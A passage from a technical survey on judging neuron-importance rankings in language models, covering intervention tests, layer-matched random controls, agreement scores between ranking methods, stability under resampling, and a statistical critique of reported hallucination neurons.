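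Keeping each activation in its natural range does not fully solve the problem, because the combination can still be one the network does not normally produce. Swapping n1 alone gives it an ordinary value, but n1 no longer matches the product n3·n4, which never happens in the intact network. The resulting output of 0 never occurs there either. Swapping n1, n3 and n4 together avoids this mismatch among the neurons that affect the output. A test at small k often has to create such mismatches because it changes only part of a group.

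### Compensation by other neurons

*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) describes self-repair as later components compensating when earlier ones are ablated. Researchers have reported several forms, including backup attention heads that take over from ablated ones and a head in GPT-2 Small that suppresses whatever word the model is about to predict. Removing the source of a prediction also reduces that suppression, so the output falls by less than the source contributed.

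Suppose the four-neuron network also had a later neuron, r = n1/2, that the network subtracted from its output. The output would then be n1 − r + n3·n4 = 1.5z. Zeroing n1 also sets r to zero and leaves z, a drop of 0.5z. If the experimenter holds r at its original value while zeroing n1, the output falls to 0.5z, a drop of z. Both figures are correct, but the first is relevant to controlling the output and the second to measuring n1's direct contribution. Anyone comparing rankings has to choose one, because later neurons may offset the effects of one ranking's top neurons more than another's.

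It is tempting to think of the compensating component as a reserve that switches on after the damage. Ahmad and colleagues argue that it is already at work in the intact model, like r. They studied true-or-false judgements in four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In each model, one or two neurons carried 53% to 57% of the effect on the judgement. They set these core neurons to a series of doses and measured what later components contributed at each one. For a component r the proposed rule is

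E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ

where own_r is its contribution when the core carries no class signal, and γ_r shows how it responds to the core. A negative γ_r means that the component works against the core even before any ablation.

Of the 81 later components Ahmad and colleagues tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the results at intermediate doses, with R² between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model, which favours a steady response over a sudden switch. The researchers had selected components whose weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, so the proportion of opposing components may differ elsewhere.

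A neuron's importance in a ranking therefore depends on what else has changed in the model. One neuron in Gemma-2-9B lowered the margin for the correct judgement by 2.1 when the model was intact, but raised it by as much as 3.9 once the researchers had pushed the core far enough the other way. This neuron would count as an obstacle to correct judgements in a test that intervenes on one neuron at a time, but could count among the most useful neurons in a test that had already disabled the core.

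Neurons within a selected set can also substitute for one another. In a second experiment, Yavuz used questions that require two steps, such as a riddle that leads from *The Lion King* to Simba and then to Scar. He chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a simpler question whose answer is the intermediate one, Simba in this example. This made the three models tested prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases, while the same replacement in random neurons never did.

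Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each set. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common each changed the preferred answer. Two rankings could therefore pass the same test with entirely different top neurons. Such pairs of subsets were more common when the model's confidence in its original answer was lower, though Yavuz chose the cut-off for that comparison after seeing some of the results.

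The replacement value matters here too. Substituting activations from an unrelated two-step question also removed most of the model's margin for the correct answer, between 85% and 92% in the typical case. Part of the effect therefore came from disrupting the answer in general, rather than from transferring "Simba".

### Random neurons in the same layers

As with probes, a ranking can do well in an intervention test just by favouring the right layers. A layer-matched control checks for this by changing as many random neurons in each layer as the ranking selected there. Eswar and colleagues used this control in the second part of their audit, where they looked for neuron rows related to refusal. In LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, zeroing the rows that LRP selected raised the share of harmful requests that the model refused. The table compares the resulting refusal rates with the average for three random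 selections from the same layers.

| Type of harmful request | Rows selected by LRP | Random rows in the same layers |
|---|---|---|
| Hate | 0.814 | 0.274 |
| Crime | 0.926 | 0.264 |
| Adult content | 0.498 | 0.043 |
| Medical | 0.768 | 0.003 |
| Legal | 0.560 | 0.005 |

Zeroing the rows LRP selected gives refusal rates 0.46 to 0.77 higher than zeroing random rows, so the layers alone do not explain the result. But zeroing random rows also changes refusal. On the hate requests, it lowered the rate below the intact model's 0.488, so only about 0.33 of the 0.54 gap between the two columns is an increase over the intact model. The audit reports this control for only one model and one ranking method.

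The same control gives a less favourable result for LRP in the perplexity part of the audit. Zeroing the 30% of rows that LRP ranked least important gave a perplexity of 830, while zeroing the same number of random rows in each layer gave 459. LRP's choice of layers helped, since unmatched random rows did far worse, but its choice of rows within those layers was worse than random. For IG, the selected rows gave 98 and the matched random rows 1,301, so its choice of rows within layers helped a great deal. Comparing only with unmatched random rows would have hidden this difference.

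Eswar and colleagues also use the refusal experiment to answer the objection that zeroing so many rows puts the network into unfamiliar states. They argue that zeroing random rows in the same layers disturbs the network in a similar way but does not raise refusal. They add that the edited models stay fluent and still answer harmless requests, so a broken model cannot explain the result.

This reply is convincing for hate and crime, where perplexity rose by only 2 to 4 points and the models refused at most 8% of the matched harmless requests. Even there, accuracy on school mathematics problems fell by 0.22 to 0.34, and the models refused far more of the harmless requests in a harder test set. The reply is weak for medical and legal requests, where zeroing about 10% of the rows raised perplexity to between 40 and 52 and reduced mathematics accuracy to about zero. The largest lead over random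 rows was for medical requests, so it comes from a badly damaged model.

A matched control can also remove the apparent advantage of a ranking. In *Language Unalignability*, Hsieh and Lian (2026) trained nine multilingual models to translate between Chinese and Yami, an endangered language of Taiwan. They restricted the feed-forward updates to neurons selected by LAPE in one condition and to an equally small random set in another. In the main comparison, the LAPE neurons scored 0.29 BLEU higher (a measure of translation quality from 0 to 100), with an interval from −0.82 to 1.24. Nine models are too few to show that the two sets are equivalent, and all conditions also trained the attention layers, which may account for most of what the models learned. The experiment tests whether training these neurons helps, not whether the model already uses them.

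Different sets of neurons can pass a layer-matched control. LRP and IG both raised refusal in all four models of the audit, but only 3% to 6% of the rows in either method's top 1% were in both. IG raised refusal more than LRP in nine of ten comparisons on the two smaller LLaMA models, and the methods were evenly matched on the larger LLaMA and on Qwen3-8B.

Eswar and colleagues claim only that the selected rows are sufficient and specific. They note that claiming to have found the mechanism behind refusal would also require testing whether those rows are necessary. A higher refusal rate shows that changing one ranking's rows is more effective, but changing many other sets of rows could produce the same behaviour.

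## Agreement between ranking methods

Retraining results depend on the choice of probe, and intervention results depend on how the experimenter changes the neurons. Fan and colleagues proposed a comparison that requires neither retraining nor intervention. They run several ranking methods on the same network and concept, then score each ranking by how much its top neurons overlap with those of the others. They hypothesize that neurons found by many methods carry more information about the concept, so agreement may signal that a ranking is correct.

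Agreement between methods is the strongest evidence that a neuron is related to a concept when the methods make unrelated mistakes. Two random lists of ten neurons out of 768 share 0.13 neurons on average, so a neuron that two methods both list is unlikely to be a coincidence. If the methods have nothing in common except the network and the concept, the most likely explanation is that the neuron is related to the concept. This conclusion depends on that condition and applies only to the kind of relation that the methods measure.

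### Two agreement scores

Let S_m be the top s neurons of method m, and let M be the number of methods. AvgOverlap is the average intersection over union with each of the other methods:

AvgOverlap(m) = 1/(M − 1) × Σ |S_m ∩ S_j| / |S_m ∪ S_j|, summed over all j ≠ m

NeuronVote first combines the other methods' lists by a Borda count, a voting rule that gives more points for higher places. A neuron earns s points for each first place, s − 1 for each second place, and so on, with nothing from a method that doesn't list it. The s neurons with the most points form a set B_m, and the score is

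NeuronVote(m) = |S_m ∩ B_m| / |S_m ∪ B_m|

Here are both scores for three invented lists of five neurons:

| Method | Top five, in order | AvgOverlap | NeuronVote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a, b, c, d, e | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| 2 | a, b, f, g, h | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| 3 | i, a, e, j, k | 0.18 | 0.11 |

Methods 1 and 2 share a and b, two of the eight neurons that appear on either list, so their overlap is 0.25. Methods 1 and 3 share a and e, and their overlap is also 0.25. Methods 2 and 3 share only a, one of nine neurons, so their overlap is 0.11. Methods 2 and 3 therefore tie on AvgOverlap at 0.18, the average of 0.25 and 0.11.

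NeuronVote gives methods 2 and 3 different scores. When methods 1 and 3 vote on method 2, neuron a gets 9 points, i gets 5, b and e get 4 each, and c gets 3. Method 2 lists only a and b from this group, so it scores 2/8. When methods 1 and 2 vote on method 3, the winners are a, b, c and f, with d and g tied for fifth. Method 3 lists only a, so it scores 1/9. It also shares e with method 1, but e gets only one point because method 1 ranks it last.

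Fan and colleagues wanted a method to score higher when the other methods' lists include its first-ranked neuron than when they include its tenth. NeuronVote does this only in part, because it uses the order of the other methods' lists but treats the list being scored as an unordered set. Reversing method 1's list would therefore leave its own score at 0.43.

### Rank correlations and rank-biased overlap

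The standard measures of agreement between two rankings are Spearman's correlation, which correlates the items' positions in the two rankings, and Kendall's τ. Kendall's τ is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Both measures require the two lists to contain the same items, but lists of each method's top s neurons usually don't.

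Correlating the full rankings avoids this problem, but the result then depends mostly on the irrelevant neurons. A layer of 768 neurons has 294,528 pairs, and only 7,625 of them (2.6%) include a neuron from the top ten. Two rankings that have the same top ten in the same order but are unrelated below that have an expected τ of 0.026. Swapping places 1 to 10 with places 11 to 20 in a ranking gives a τ of 0.999 between the original and the altered version, even though their top tens have no neurons in common.

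Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *A Similarity Measure for Indefinite Rankings*, designed rank-biased overlap (RBO) for lists that have only some items in common, such as the results of different search engines. Let A_d be the number of items that two lists share in their first d places, divided by d. As *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap* (2024) explains, RBO is a weighted average of this agreement over all depths:

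RBO = (1 − p) × (A_1 + p A_2 + p² A_3 + …)

The parameter p lies between 0 and 1, and a smaller p puts more weight on the top of the lists. With p = 0.5, the first five places contribute 0.88 to RBO for methods 1 and 2 but only 0.19 for methods 1 and 3, although both pairs have an intersection over union of 0.25. Deeper places could add at most 0.03. RBO uses the order of both lists, which NeuronVote doesn't. Webber and colleagues also extended it to tied ranks, which are common in lasso rankings because lasso sets many weights to exactly zero. The experimenter has to choose p, and a different p can change which pair of rankings looks closer.

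*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes several simpler measures by Krishna and colleagues for comparing explanations of a model's predictions. Feature agreement is the share of the top k items that two methods have in common, and rank agreement counts only the items that both methods put in the same position. Methods 1 and 2 score 0.4 on both measures, while methods 1 and 3 score 0.4 on feature agreement and 0 on rank agreement. Signed rank agreement also requires the items' scores to have the same sign. For neurons, this would distinguish a method that ranks a neuron highly because its activation rises with the concept from one that ranks it highly because its activation falls.

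### How much overlap chance produces

Suppose two methods each pick k of N neurons at random. Each neuron in one set has a probability of k/N of being in the other, so the sets share k²/N neurons on average. With 768 neurons and k = 100, that is 13. Dividing by the size of the union gives an intersection over union of about

(k²/N) / (2k − k²/N) = k / (2N − k)

which is 0.07 for k = 100. For the top 10, 30 and 50, the values are 0.007, 0.020 and 0.034, with an average of 0.020. The random baseline of Fan and colleagues, averaged over the same three sizes, scored 0.021.

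The agreement expected by chance rises with k. At k = 384, half the layer, two random sets share half their neurons on average, which gives an intersection over union of about 1/3. Agreement scores are therefore comparable only at the same k and the same layer size, unless the experimenter corrects for chance.

### Six methods in three models

Fan and colleagues compared Probeless, IoU, Gaussian and three linear probes, one each with a lasso, ridge and elastic net penalty. They call the elastic net ranking LCA. They applied the methods to BERT, RoBERTa and XLM-R, which all have 768 neurons per layer. The concepts were 20 part-of-speech tags, three semantic tags, such as present tense, and ten chunking tags, which mark where phrases begin and continue. For each concept, they paired the words with the tag with an equal number of words without it. They scored each ranking against the others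 at s = 10, 30 and 50.

These are the average scores for part of speech in layers 1, 6 and 12 of BERT:

| Ranking | AvgOverlap | NeuronVote |
|---|---|---|
| Probeless | 0.269 | 0.532 |
| Elastic net | 0.258 | 0.514 |
| Lasso | 0.240 | 0.473 |
| Ridge | 0.177 | 0.362 |
| IoU | 0.156 | 0.365 |
| Gaussian | 0.086 | 0.169 |
| Random | 0.021 | 0.021 |

Even Gaussian scores well above chance. Fan and colleagues conclude that Probeless is the most consistent method, and it has the highest NeuronVote in 23 of 27 cases across three models, three tasks and three layers. For part of speech, it leads in every layer of RoBERTa and XLM-R. Its lead in BERT is less secure because it comes from layer 12, where Probeless scores 0.515 and the elastic net scores 0.391. Across BERT's input embeddings and twelve layers, the elastic net scores higher in nine of 13 cases, and both methods average 0.53.

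A method's agreement score can fall because its own ranking got worse or because the other methods' rankings did. Between layers 6 and 12 of RoBERTa, the elastic net's score falls from 0.495 to 0.380, while ridge's rises from 0.491 to 0.510. Fan and colleagues interpret the elastic net's low score in the last layer as a weakness of the method there, but the scores show only that the methods' positions relative to each other changed, not which of the two rankings got worse.

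The study's abstract states that the ranking methods "share over 60% of their rankings", but the best method's AvgOverlap is 0.269. These figures seem to conflict because they use different scales and cover different pairs of methods. If two lists of equal length share a fraction f of their neurons, their intersection over union is f/(2 − f). In BERT, Probeless and the elastic net shared up to 66% of their top neurons, or an intersection over union of 0.49. The elastic net and lasso shared up to 64%.

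These were the closest pairs. Ridge shared at most 29% with any other method, Probeless and IoU shared at most 30%, and Gaussian overlapped little with any of them. The AvgOverlap scores of all six methods average 0.20, so a typical pair shares about a third of its top neurons, which is far more than chance but about half the headline figure.

### Voters with a common bias

Agreement is evidence of correctness only to the extent that the methods are independent. These six are not independent, because four are trained classifiers, and three of those are the same linear probe with different penalties.

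Fan and colleagues warn that a majority of similar methods could form a "lobby" and skew the result. If three of six methods produce identical lists, each of the three has an AvgOverlap of at least 2/5, or 0.4, even if it shares nothing with the other methods. That is higher than Probeless's 0.269. A method that finds correct but entirely different neurons would score near zero.

They reply that a large and varied set of methods makes these problems unlikely in practice, and that comparing the methods in pairs would expose a lobby. They also rescored the methods using each of the 15 combinations of Gaussian, IoU, lasso and ridge as voters. Probeless beat the elastic net in 12 of them. The elastic net won only when lasso was a voter, and its one clear win, by 0.516 to 0.449, came when lasso was the only voter. With IoU as the only voter, Probeless won by 0.274 to 0.216.

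The reply is sound for Probeless, whose lead over the elastic net does not depend on a group of linear probes. It is weaker for the elastic net, whose agreement with IoU or ridge is less than half its agreement with lasso.

Methods that look different can also share a bias. Probeless and penalised probes both favour neurons with large activations, such as n2 in the four-neuron network, so Probeless and lasso can agree on a neuron because of its scale unless the experimenter standardises the activations first. IoU and Gaussian, which are insensitive to scale, agree much less with Probeless.

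Another of Fan and colleagues' results also suggests that scale explains some of the agreement. As a case study they introduced MeanSelect, which removes the scale by dividing the difference between means by the neuron's range. Its NeuronVote for part of speech was lower than Probeless's in all nine combinations of model and layer, by as much as 0.328 to 0.580. Scale can't be the whole explanation, since ridge is also sensitive to it and has a low score. Repeating the experiment on standardised activations would show how much of the agreement remains.

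The hypothesis also needs evidence that neurons found by many methods are more informative. The study's only other measure, the accuracy of a retrained classifier, ranks the methods differently. Ridge has the highest accuracy of the four methods tested this way, but the lowest NeuronVote. A bias towards rankings from classifiers would explain why ridge beats Probeless on accuracy, but not why it also beats lasso.

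Agreement among methods that all measure encoding cannot establish that a network uses a neuron, even if the methods are independent. In the four-neuron network, Probeless and the linear probes with either penalty rank n2 first. If gradient-based attribution, which ranks n1 first, is added to the comparison, the AvgOverlap at s = 1 is 2/3 for each of the other three methods and zero for attribution. Neuron n2 does encode the concept, but it has no effect on the output, while n1 does. A researcher who took the agreement as evidence of use would therefore reject the only ranking that starts with a neuron the network uses.

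### A bloc that fails the intervention test

The 2026 audit of neuron rows by Eswar and colleagues contains a real case of this kind, although it concerns importance for predicting text in general rather than for a concept. Three of its rankings, Magnitude, Wanda and MeanActivation, use the sizes of weights or activations. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, the Spearman correlations among these three range from 0.71 to 0.88. The two attribution rankings, LRP and IG, correlate at 0.65 with each other but at between −0.30 and −0.58 with the other three.

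For each ranking, the table gives the average correlation with the other four and the perplexity after zeroing the 30% of rows that the ranking places lowest. A good ranking keeps this perplexity low.

| Ranking | Average correlation with the other four | Perplexity, least important zeroed |
|---|---|---|
| MeanActivation | 0.20 | 140,000 |
| Magnitude | 0.20 | 1,050,000 |
| Wanda | 0.15 | 360,000 |
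| LRP | −0.11 | 830 |
| IG | −0.18 | 98 |

An agreement score would put the three worst rankings on top and the best one last. The scores depend on which rankings are included. Without Wanda and MeanActivation, average agreement would be −0.33 for Magnitude and positive for both LRP and IG. The choice of measure doesn't explain the result either, because the sets of rows that the rankings select for zeroing show the same pattern. When each ranking selects 30% of the rows, chance gives an intersection over union of 0.18, but LRP's overlap with each of the three worst rankings is at most 0.13.

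Comparing the methods in pairs would reveal this group of methods that agree, as Fan and colleagues suggest. But it would reveal two such groups, and the intervention, not the correlations, indicates which one to believe.

Low agreement between two rankings isn't evidence that either is wrong. LRP and IG both raised refusal although they shared only 3% to 6% of their top rows. That overlap is 6 to 12 times the 0.5% expected by chance, but both would still get a low agreement score.

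### Rows on which two methods agree or disagree

Eswar and colleagues also tested agreement by intervention. They compared Consensus, their average of LRP and IG, with the rows that both methods select, the rows that only one selects, and an average with IG's positions randomly shuffled. The table gives perplexity after zeroing the rows selected at the 30% level from the bottom ("least") or top ("most") of the rankings. The intact models have perplexities of 10.6 and 18.6.

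| Rows zeroed | LLaMA-3.1-8B, least | LLaMA-3.1-8B, most | Qwen3-8B, least | Qwen3-8B, most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | 66 | 1.54 million | 187 | 28.3 million |
| Selected by both LRP and IG | 10.7 | 1.39 million | 20.9 | 159,000 |
| Selected by LRP only | 28 | 3.32 million | 63 | 58.9 million |
| Selected by IG only | 28 | 1.88 million | 42 | 15.6 million |
| LRP averaged with shuffled IG | 119 | 1.96 million | 276 | 41.2 million |

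The rows that both methods rank lowest are the safest to remove, with almost no damage to LLaMA-3.1-8B, which favours the hypothesis. But the rows that only LRP selects beat Consensus at both ends of the ranking in both models, which seems to count against it. Eswar and colleagues conclude that the rows on which the methods disagree carry the stronger causal signal, and suggest designing combined rankings around disagreement.

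However, these comparisons may be between sets of different sizes. At the 30% level, LRP and IG have an intersection over union of about 0.49 in LLaMA-3.1-8B, so they share about two thirds of their selected rows. By definition, the shared set should then contain about 20% of all rows, and each exclusive set about 10%. Zeroing fewer rows does less damage, regardless of which rows they are.

The audit's main results allow a rough correction for set size. When Consensus zeroes 10% of the rows, perplexity is 16 in LLaMA-3.1-8B and 29 in Qwen3-8B, compared with 28 and 63 for the rows that only LRP selects. At roughly equal size, then, the averaged ranking is better at finding rows the model can do without, and the apparent advantage of disagreement disappears. The advantage of agreement remains, since Consensus reaches 30 and 69 with 20% of the rows. But the shared set's perplexity of 10.7 is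 lower even than the 12.6 that Consensus reaches with 5%, so that set may have been smaller than its definition implies. The correction remains an estimate because the tables for these controls don't list the number of rows.

The results for the most important rows can't settle the question, because the models have collapsed in every case. Qwen3-8B chooses among about 152,000 tokens, so the shared set's perplexity of 159,000 is no better than a uniform guess. The audit describes this result as a catastrophic consequence of requiring agreement, but the shared set breaks the model as thoroughly as a set that gives a perplexity of 28 million.

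The shuffled average is a useful control because it keeps the averaging but removes IG's information. Eswar and colleagues point out that it does worse than Consensus, so averaging alone doesn't explain the result. Yet it does much better than LRP alone, which had a perplexity of 830 in LLaMA-3.1-8B and 724 in Qwen3-8B. In log perplexity, averaging with random positions achieves 77% of Consensus's improvement over LRP in LLaMA-3.1-8B and 71% in Qwen3-8B. Most of the gain from combining LRP with a second ranking therefore doesn't require the second ranking to be informative. IG alone, with perplexities of 98 and 229, is also better than the shuffled average, and Consensus improves modestly on IG.

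### Objections from research on explanations

Researchers had this debate earlier about methods that explain individual predictions by ranking input words according to how much each contributed to the model's answer. Jain and Wallace argued that attention weights are not explanations because they correlate only weakly with attribution scores, and later studies presented higher correlations as evidence of better explanations.

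Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022), in *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, tested whether the attribution methods agree with each other well enough to serve as a standard. They compared five of them on two models, DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT) and an older recurrent network, using five datasets and Kendall's τ. Two of the methods, Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP, approximate the same quantity, known as SHAP. Grad-SHAP builds on integrated gradients, while Deep-SHAP builds on another method, DeepLIFT. These are the average correlations for the sentiment of single sentences from film reviews:

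| Pair of methods | DistilBERT | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients and Grad-SHAP | 0.50 | 0.97 |
| DeepLIFT and Deep-SHAP | 0.45 | 0.87 |
| Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP | 0.04 | 0.81 |
| Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT | 0.05 | 0.87 |

In DistilBERT, methods that share an implementation agree moderately, but two methods meant to estimate the same quantity barely agree. Agreement there depends more on how the methods compute their scores than on what they are meant to estimate, which is the bloc problem again. Changing only the model can also take the same pair of methods from near-perfect agreement to almost none.

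Neely and colleagues give two more reasons not to evaluate methods by how well they agree. Explanations that highlight mostly the same words can still have a τ near zero (0.01 in one of their examples). There may also be no single ideal ranking that every method should match. They write that without an independent answer to compare against, rank correlation shows only "whether or not two rankings are similar". The group's earlier workshop paper, *Order in the Court* (2021), reached the same conclusion.

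The objection about low τ applies less to Fan and colleagues, who compare only the top neurons. The point about a single ideal still applies fully, and they make it themselves by arguing that different sets of neurons can carry the same concept. If no single set is correct, a ranking's distance from the majority can't measure its error. Neely and colleagues recommend checking explanations against human intuition instead, which is possible for words in a sentence but hardly possible for neurons in a hidden layer.

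Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) extend the criticism to deletion tests in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*. Deleting one word and measuring the change in the output is itself an attribution method, called leave-one-out, so a deletion test would measure only how similar a ranking is to leave-one-out. They compared leave-one-out with two other methods, Marg and HEDGE, on a BERT sentiment classifier, and found that the method most similar to each test scored best on it. Leave-one-out scored best when the test deleted words, Marg when the test replaced them with words to which BERT assigned high probability, and HEDGE when the test used padding in a way that matched HEDGE's own procedure.

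If this argument is right, intervention tests are agreement tests with a single voter. The experiment supports the practical side of the argument, and comparisons of neuron rankings are sensitive to the replacement value in the same way. But unlike agreement with another ranking, an intervention directly measures the effect on the output that defines use, though only for one kind of change. The lesson from Ju and colleagues is that a claim of use should name the intervention and, where possible, hold for more than one.

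Researchers still use agreement to combine and compare rankings. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) uses a Borda count to combine four methods of ranking neurons for emotions in a model that processes images and text. It describes the methods' disagreement as "informative rather than a defect", because each captures a different sense in which a neuron can respond to emotion. It chooses how many neurons to keep, between 32 and 512, based on a classifier's accuracy on the selected neurons, so this step also selects for encoding. *EEG-Xplain* (2026), a framework for explaining models of brain recordings, reports the average Spearman correlation between attribution methods as a supplementary measure of robustness. When the methods disagree, it recommends the one that does best on tests of faithfulness to the model, including a deletion test.

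## Stability of a ranking when the data change

Stability measures whether a method ranks the same neurons highest across different datasets, such as two sets of sentences. It differs from agreement, which compares different methods on the same data. A stable method can disagree with every other method, and two methods that agree on one dataset can both rank different neurons highest on the next.

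Resampling is the mildest change to the data. To make a bootstrap sample, the experimenter draws as many examples as the dataset contains, at random and with replacement. On average, the sample includes about 63% of the distinct examples, some of them more than once. The experimenter ranks the neurons on several bootstrap samples and averages the overlap (intersection over union) between the sets of top-ranked neurons.

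A subsampling test instead compares rankings from small samples with the ranking from all the data. *RACE* (2026) does this for neurons in Qwen3-4B with 378 programming problems. With 10 problems, the overlap with the full ranking was between 0.58 and 0.71. With 100, it reached 0.82 for the top 1% of feed-forward neurons and 0.93 for attention neurons. Part of this rise is automatic, because the full set contains each smaller sample and the overlap at 378 problems has to be 1. Comparing rankings from two separate halves of the data would be a harder test.

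A new dataset for the same concept is a larger change, and a new model is larger still. Matching neurons by position across models makes sense only if the models share an ancestor, as a model and its fine-tuned version do, because the numbering of neurons in independently trained networks is arbitrary. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) fixes a neuron rather than a concept, and uses the bootstrap to estimate how often each concept comes out as the neuron's label.

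### Identical neurons and the L1 penalty

In the four-neuron network, n1 = z and n2 = 3z, and an L1 probe selects n2 because a larger scale needs a smaller weight. Standardising, which divides each neuron by its standard deviation, removes that advantage and makes both neurons equal to z. The probe's sum is then (w1 + w2)z, so any two weights that add up to 1 predict perfectly, and the L1 penalty |w1| + |w2| is 1 for every such pair without a negative weight. Since n1 alone, n2 alone and a mixture of the two can all do equally well, the selection depends on the software. A solver that starts at zero and updates one weight at a time puts all the weight on the neuron it updates first.

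The L2 penalty has a single best solution, which gives each neuron a weight of 1/2. *A Component Lasso* (2013) recounts Zou and Hastie's result that the elastic net also gives identical inputs equal weights. *Least angle and ℓ1 penalized regression* (2008) explains that the equal weights come from strict convexity, which the L1 penalty lacks.

Real neurons are rarely identical, but strong correlation has nearly the same effect. Take two standardised neurons A and B with correlation r, whose correlations with the label are c_A and the slightly smaller c_B. If a linear probe minimises half the mean squared error plus λΣ|w|, B gets no weight as long as

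λ ≥ (c_B − r c_A) / (1 − r)

Let c_A be 0.61 and c_B be 0.60. With r = 0.5, the probe leaves B out only if λ is at least 0.59. With r = 0.98, it leaves B out when λ is at least 0.11, so at λ = 0.2 it keeps only A. With a few hundred examples, chance can easily produce a difference of 0.01, so another sample might reverse the order of the two correlations, and the probe would then keep only B. The two selections would have no neuron in common, although they carry almost the same information.

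*Sparse Learning for Variable Selection with Structures and Nonlinearities* (2019) calls such selections "highly unstable". *Random lasso* (2011) makes use of this instability. Selections from independent datasets should include different members of a correlated group, so their union recovers more of the group. The paper also points out that the elastic net pulls the weights of correlated inputs together even when their true effects differ in size or sign.

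A more stable penalty doesn't help find the neurons a network uses. For example, the L2 probe gives neurons n1 and n2 equal weight in every sample, but only n1 affects the output.

### The claim about hallucination neurons

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, reported that fewer than 0.1% of a language model's neurons are enough to predict whether it is hallucinating. They put questions from TriviaQA to a model ten times each. They kept 1,000 questions that it always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong. For each neuron they measured its share of the layer's output,

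CETT = ‖a w‖ / ‖h‖

where a is the neuron's activation, w its outgoing weights and h the layer's whole output. They then trained an L1 probe on these scores and called the neurons with positive weights H-neurons.

In Gemma 3 4B, a probe on the H-neurons classified 76.9% of new TriviaQA answers correctly, compared with 62.0% for a probe on the same number of random neurons. On biomedical questions, the figures were 71.0% and 56.0%. Gao and colleagues also multiplied the H-neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3 in six models. Higher factors generally made the models more compliant. For example, they were more likely to accept a false premise or to drop a correct answer when a user doubted it.

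The probe transferred to new datasets, but Gao and colleagues did not check whether new data would lead to the same neurons. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, did so with five diagnostics:

| Diagnostic | Measurement | Sign of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | Share of selected neurons whose correlation with some unselected neuron exceeds 0.7 in size | Above about 30% |
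| Bootstrap | Average overlap between selections from at least five resamples | Below 0.7 |
| Penalty | Share of the L1 selection that is also in an equally large L2 selection | Below 50% |
| Intervention | Effect of scaling the neurons, compared with random neurons from the same layers | No numerical threshold for the comparison |
| Other data | Overlap between selections from different datasets and models | At or near zero |

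The paper describes the thresholds as empirical guidelines, not principled bounds. The models were Gemma 3 4B and its medical version, MedGemma 4B, each with 348,160 feed-forward neurons. 2,000 questions came from each of TriviaQA, BioASQ (biomedicine) and NQ-Open (general web questions). The L1 probe selected between two and nine neurons.

Detection held up. On Gemma, the AUC, which is 0.5 at chance, was 0.811 for TriviaQA, 0.974 for BioASQ and 0.628 for NQ-Open. MedGemma scored slightly lower on all three. The first three diagnostics, run only on Gemma, went less well:

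| Dataset | Neurons selected | Strongly correlated with others | Bootstrap overlap | Also in the L2 selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 10 | 7 | 0.47 | 10% |
| BioASQ | 8 | 8 | 0.69 | 25% |
| NQ-Open | 4 | 4 | 0.45 | 0% |

(The TriviaQA row comes from a repeat of the experiment, which selected ten neurons where the main run had selected nine.)

Of the 22 neurons, 19 have a strongly correlated partner outside the selection. This is limited evidence that the choice was arbitrary, because a correlation of 0.7 isn't enough to make two neurons interchangeable. In the earlier example, r = 0.7 would exclude B only when λ is above 0.58. Each neuron's highest correlation with another ranged from 0.613 to 0.973, so some of the 22 have near-duplicates and others don't.

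The bootstrap gives the most direct evidence of stability. Two sets of equal size share 62% of their neurons at an overlap of 0.45 and 82% at 0.69. That is far above chance, but a different sample of the same questions would still have replaced about a fifth to two fifths of the neurons. However, the threshold of 0.7 is strict for sets this small. Two sets of four neurons that share three have an overlap of 0.6, so sets of four pass only if they are identical.

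Comparing L1 with L2 measures agreement between methods, not stability. Correlated neurons would lower that agreement even if the L1 probe selected the same neurons every time. Suppose four identical neurons carry a signal that needs a total weight of 1. The L2 probe gives each of them 0.25, so a lone neuron with a weight of 0.3 outranks all four. The L1 probe can put the whole weight on one of the four and rank it first.

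### What suppressing the neurons did

Cavus and colleagues next multiplied the selected neurons' activations by 0 or 2 and graded the models' answers to 500 questions, using five random seeds. The table gives the share of correct answers.

| Model and dataset | Unchanged | H-neurons suppressed | H-neurons doubled | Random neurons from the same layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, TriviaQA | 0.496 | 0.472 | 0.490 | 0.482 |
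| MedGemma, BioASQ | 0.486 | 0.477 | 0.467 | 0.504 |

The study reports p-values below 0.001 for TriviaQA and of 0.026 for BioASQ, and concludes that the H-neurons have a significant effect beyond that of random neurons. But it used McNemar's test to compare suppression with the unchanged model, not with suppression of random neurons. On TriviaQA, suppressing the H-neurons lowered accuracy by 2.4 percentage points, and suppressing random neurons lowered it by 1.4. The study reports no test of this 1.0-point difference, which amounts to five questions in 500.

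The same test could settle the matter. If b questions are right only with random neurons suppressed and c only with H-neurons suppressed, the statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c)

and it has to exceed 3.84 for significance at the 5% level. Pooling the five seeds as 2,500 independent answers would make b − c about 25, which is significant only if the two conditions disagree on no more than about 160 answers.

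The BioASQ result is weaker still. The H-neurons changed accuracy by 0.9 points, while seven random neurons changed it by 1.8 points in the opposite direction. An arbitrary set of seven neurons can therefore easily produce a change of 0.9 points.

Lower accuracy also does not show that the neurons cause hallucination. If they did, suppressing them might be expected to raise accuracy or leave it unchanged. The grading counts refusals as wrong, so the drop could reflect more false answers, more refusals or a general loss of ability, which Cavus and colleagues say they did not rule out. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (Vaddi and Vaddi, 2026) found no reliable effect. In three models, zeroing the selected neurons changed the hallucination rate by 0.19 percentage points (p = 0.316). Neither result contradicts the original finding on compliance, which is a different behaviour.

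### Detection without the same neurons

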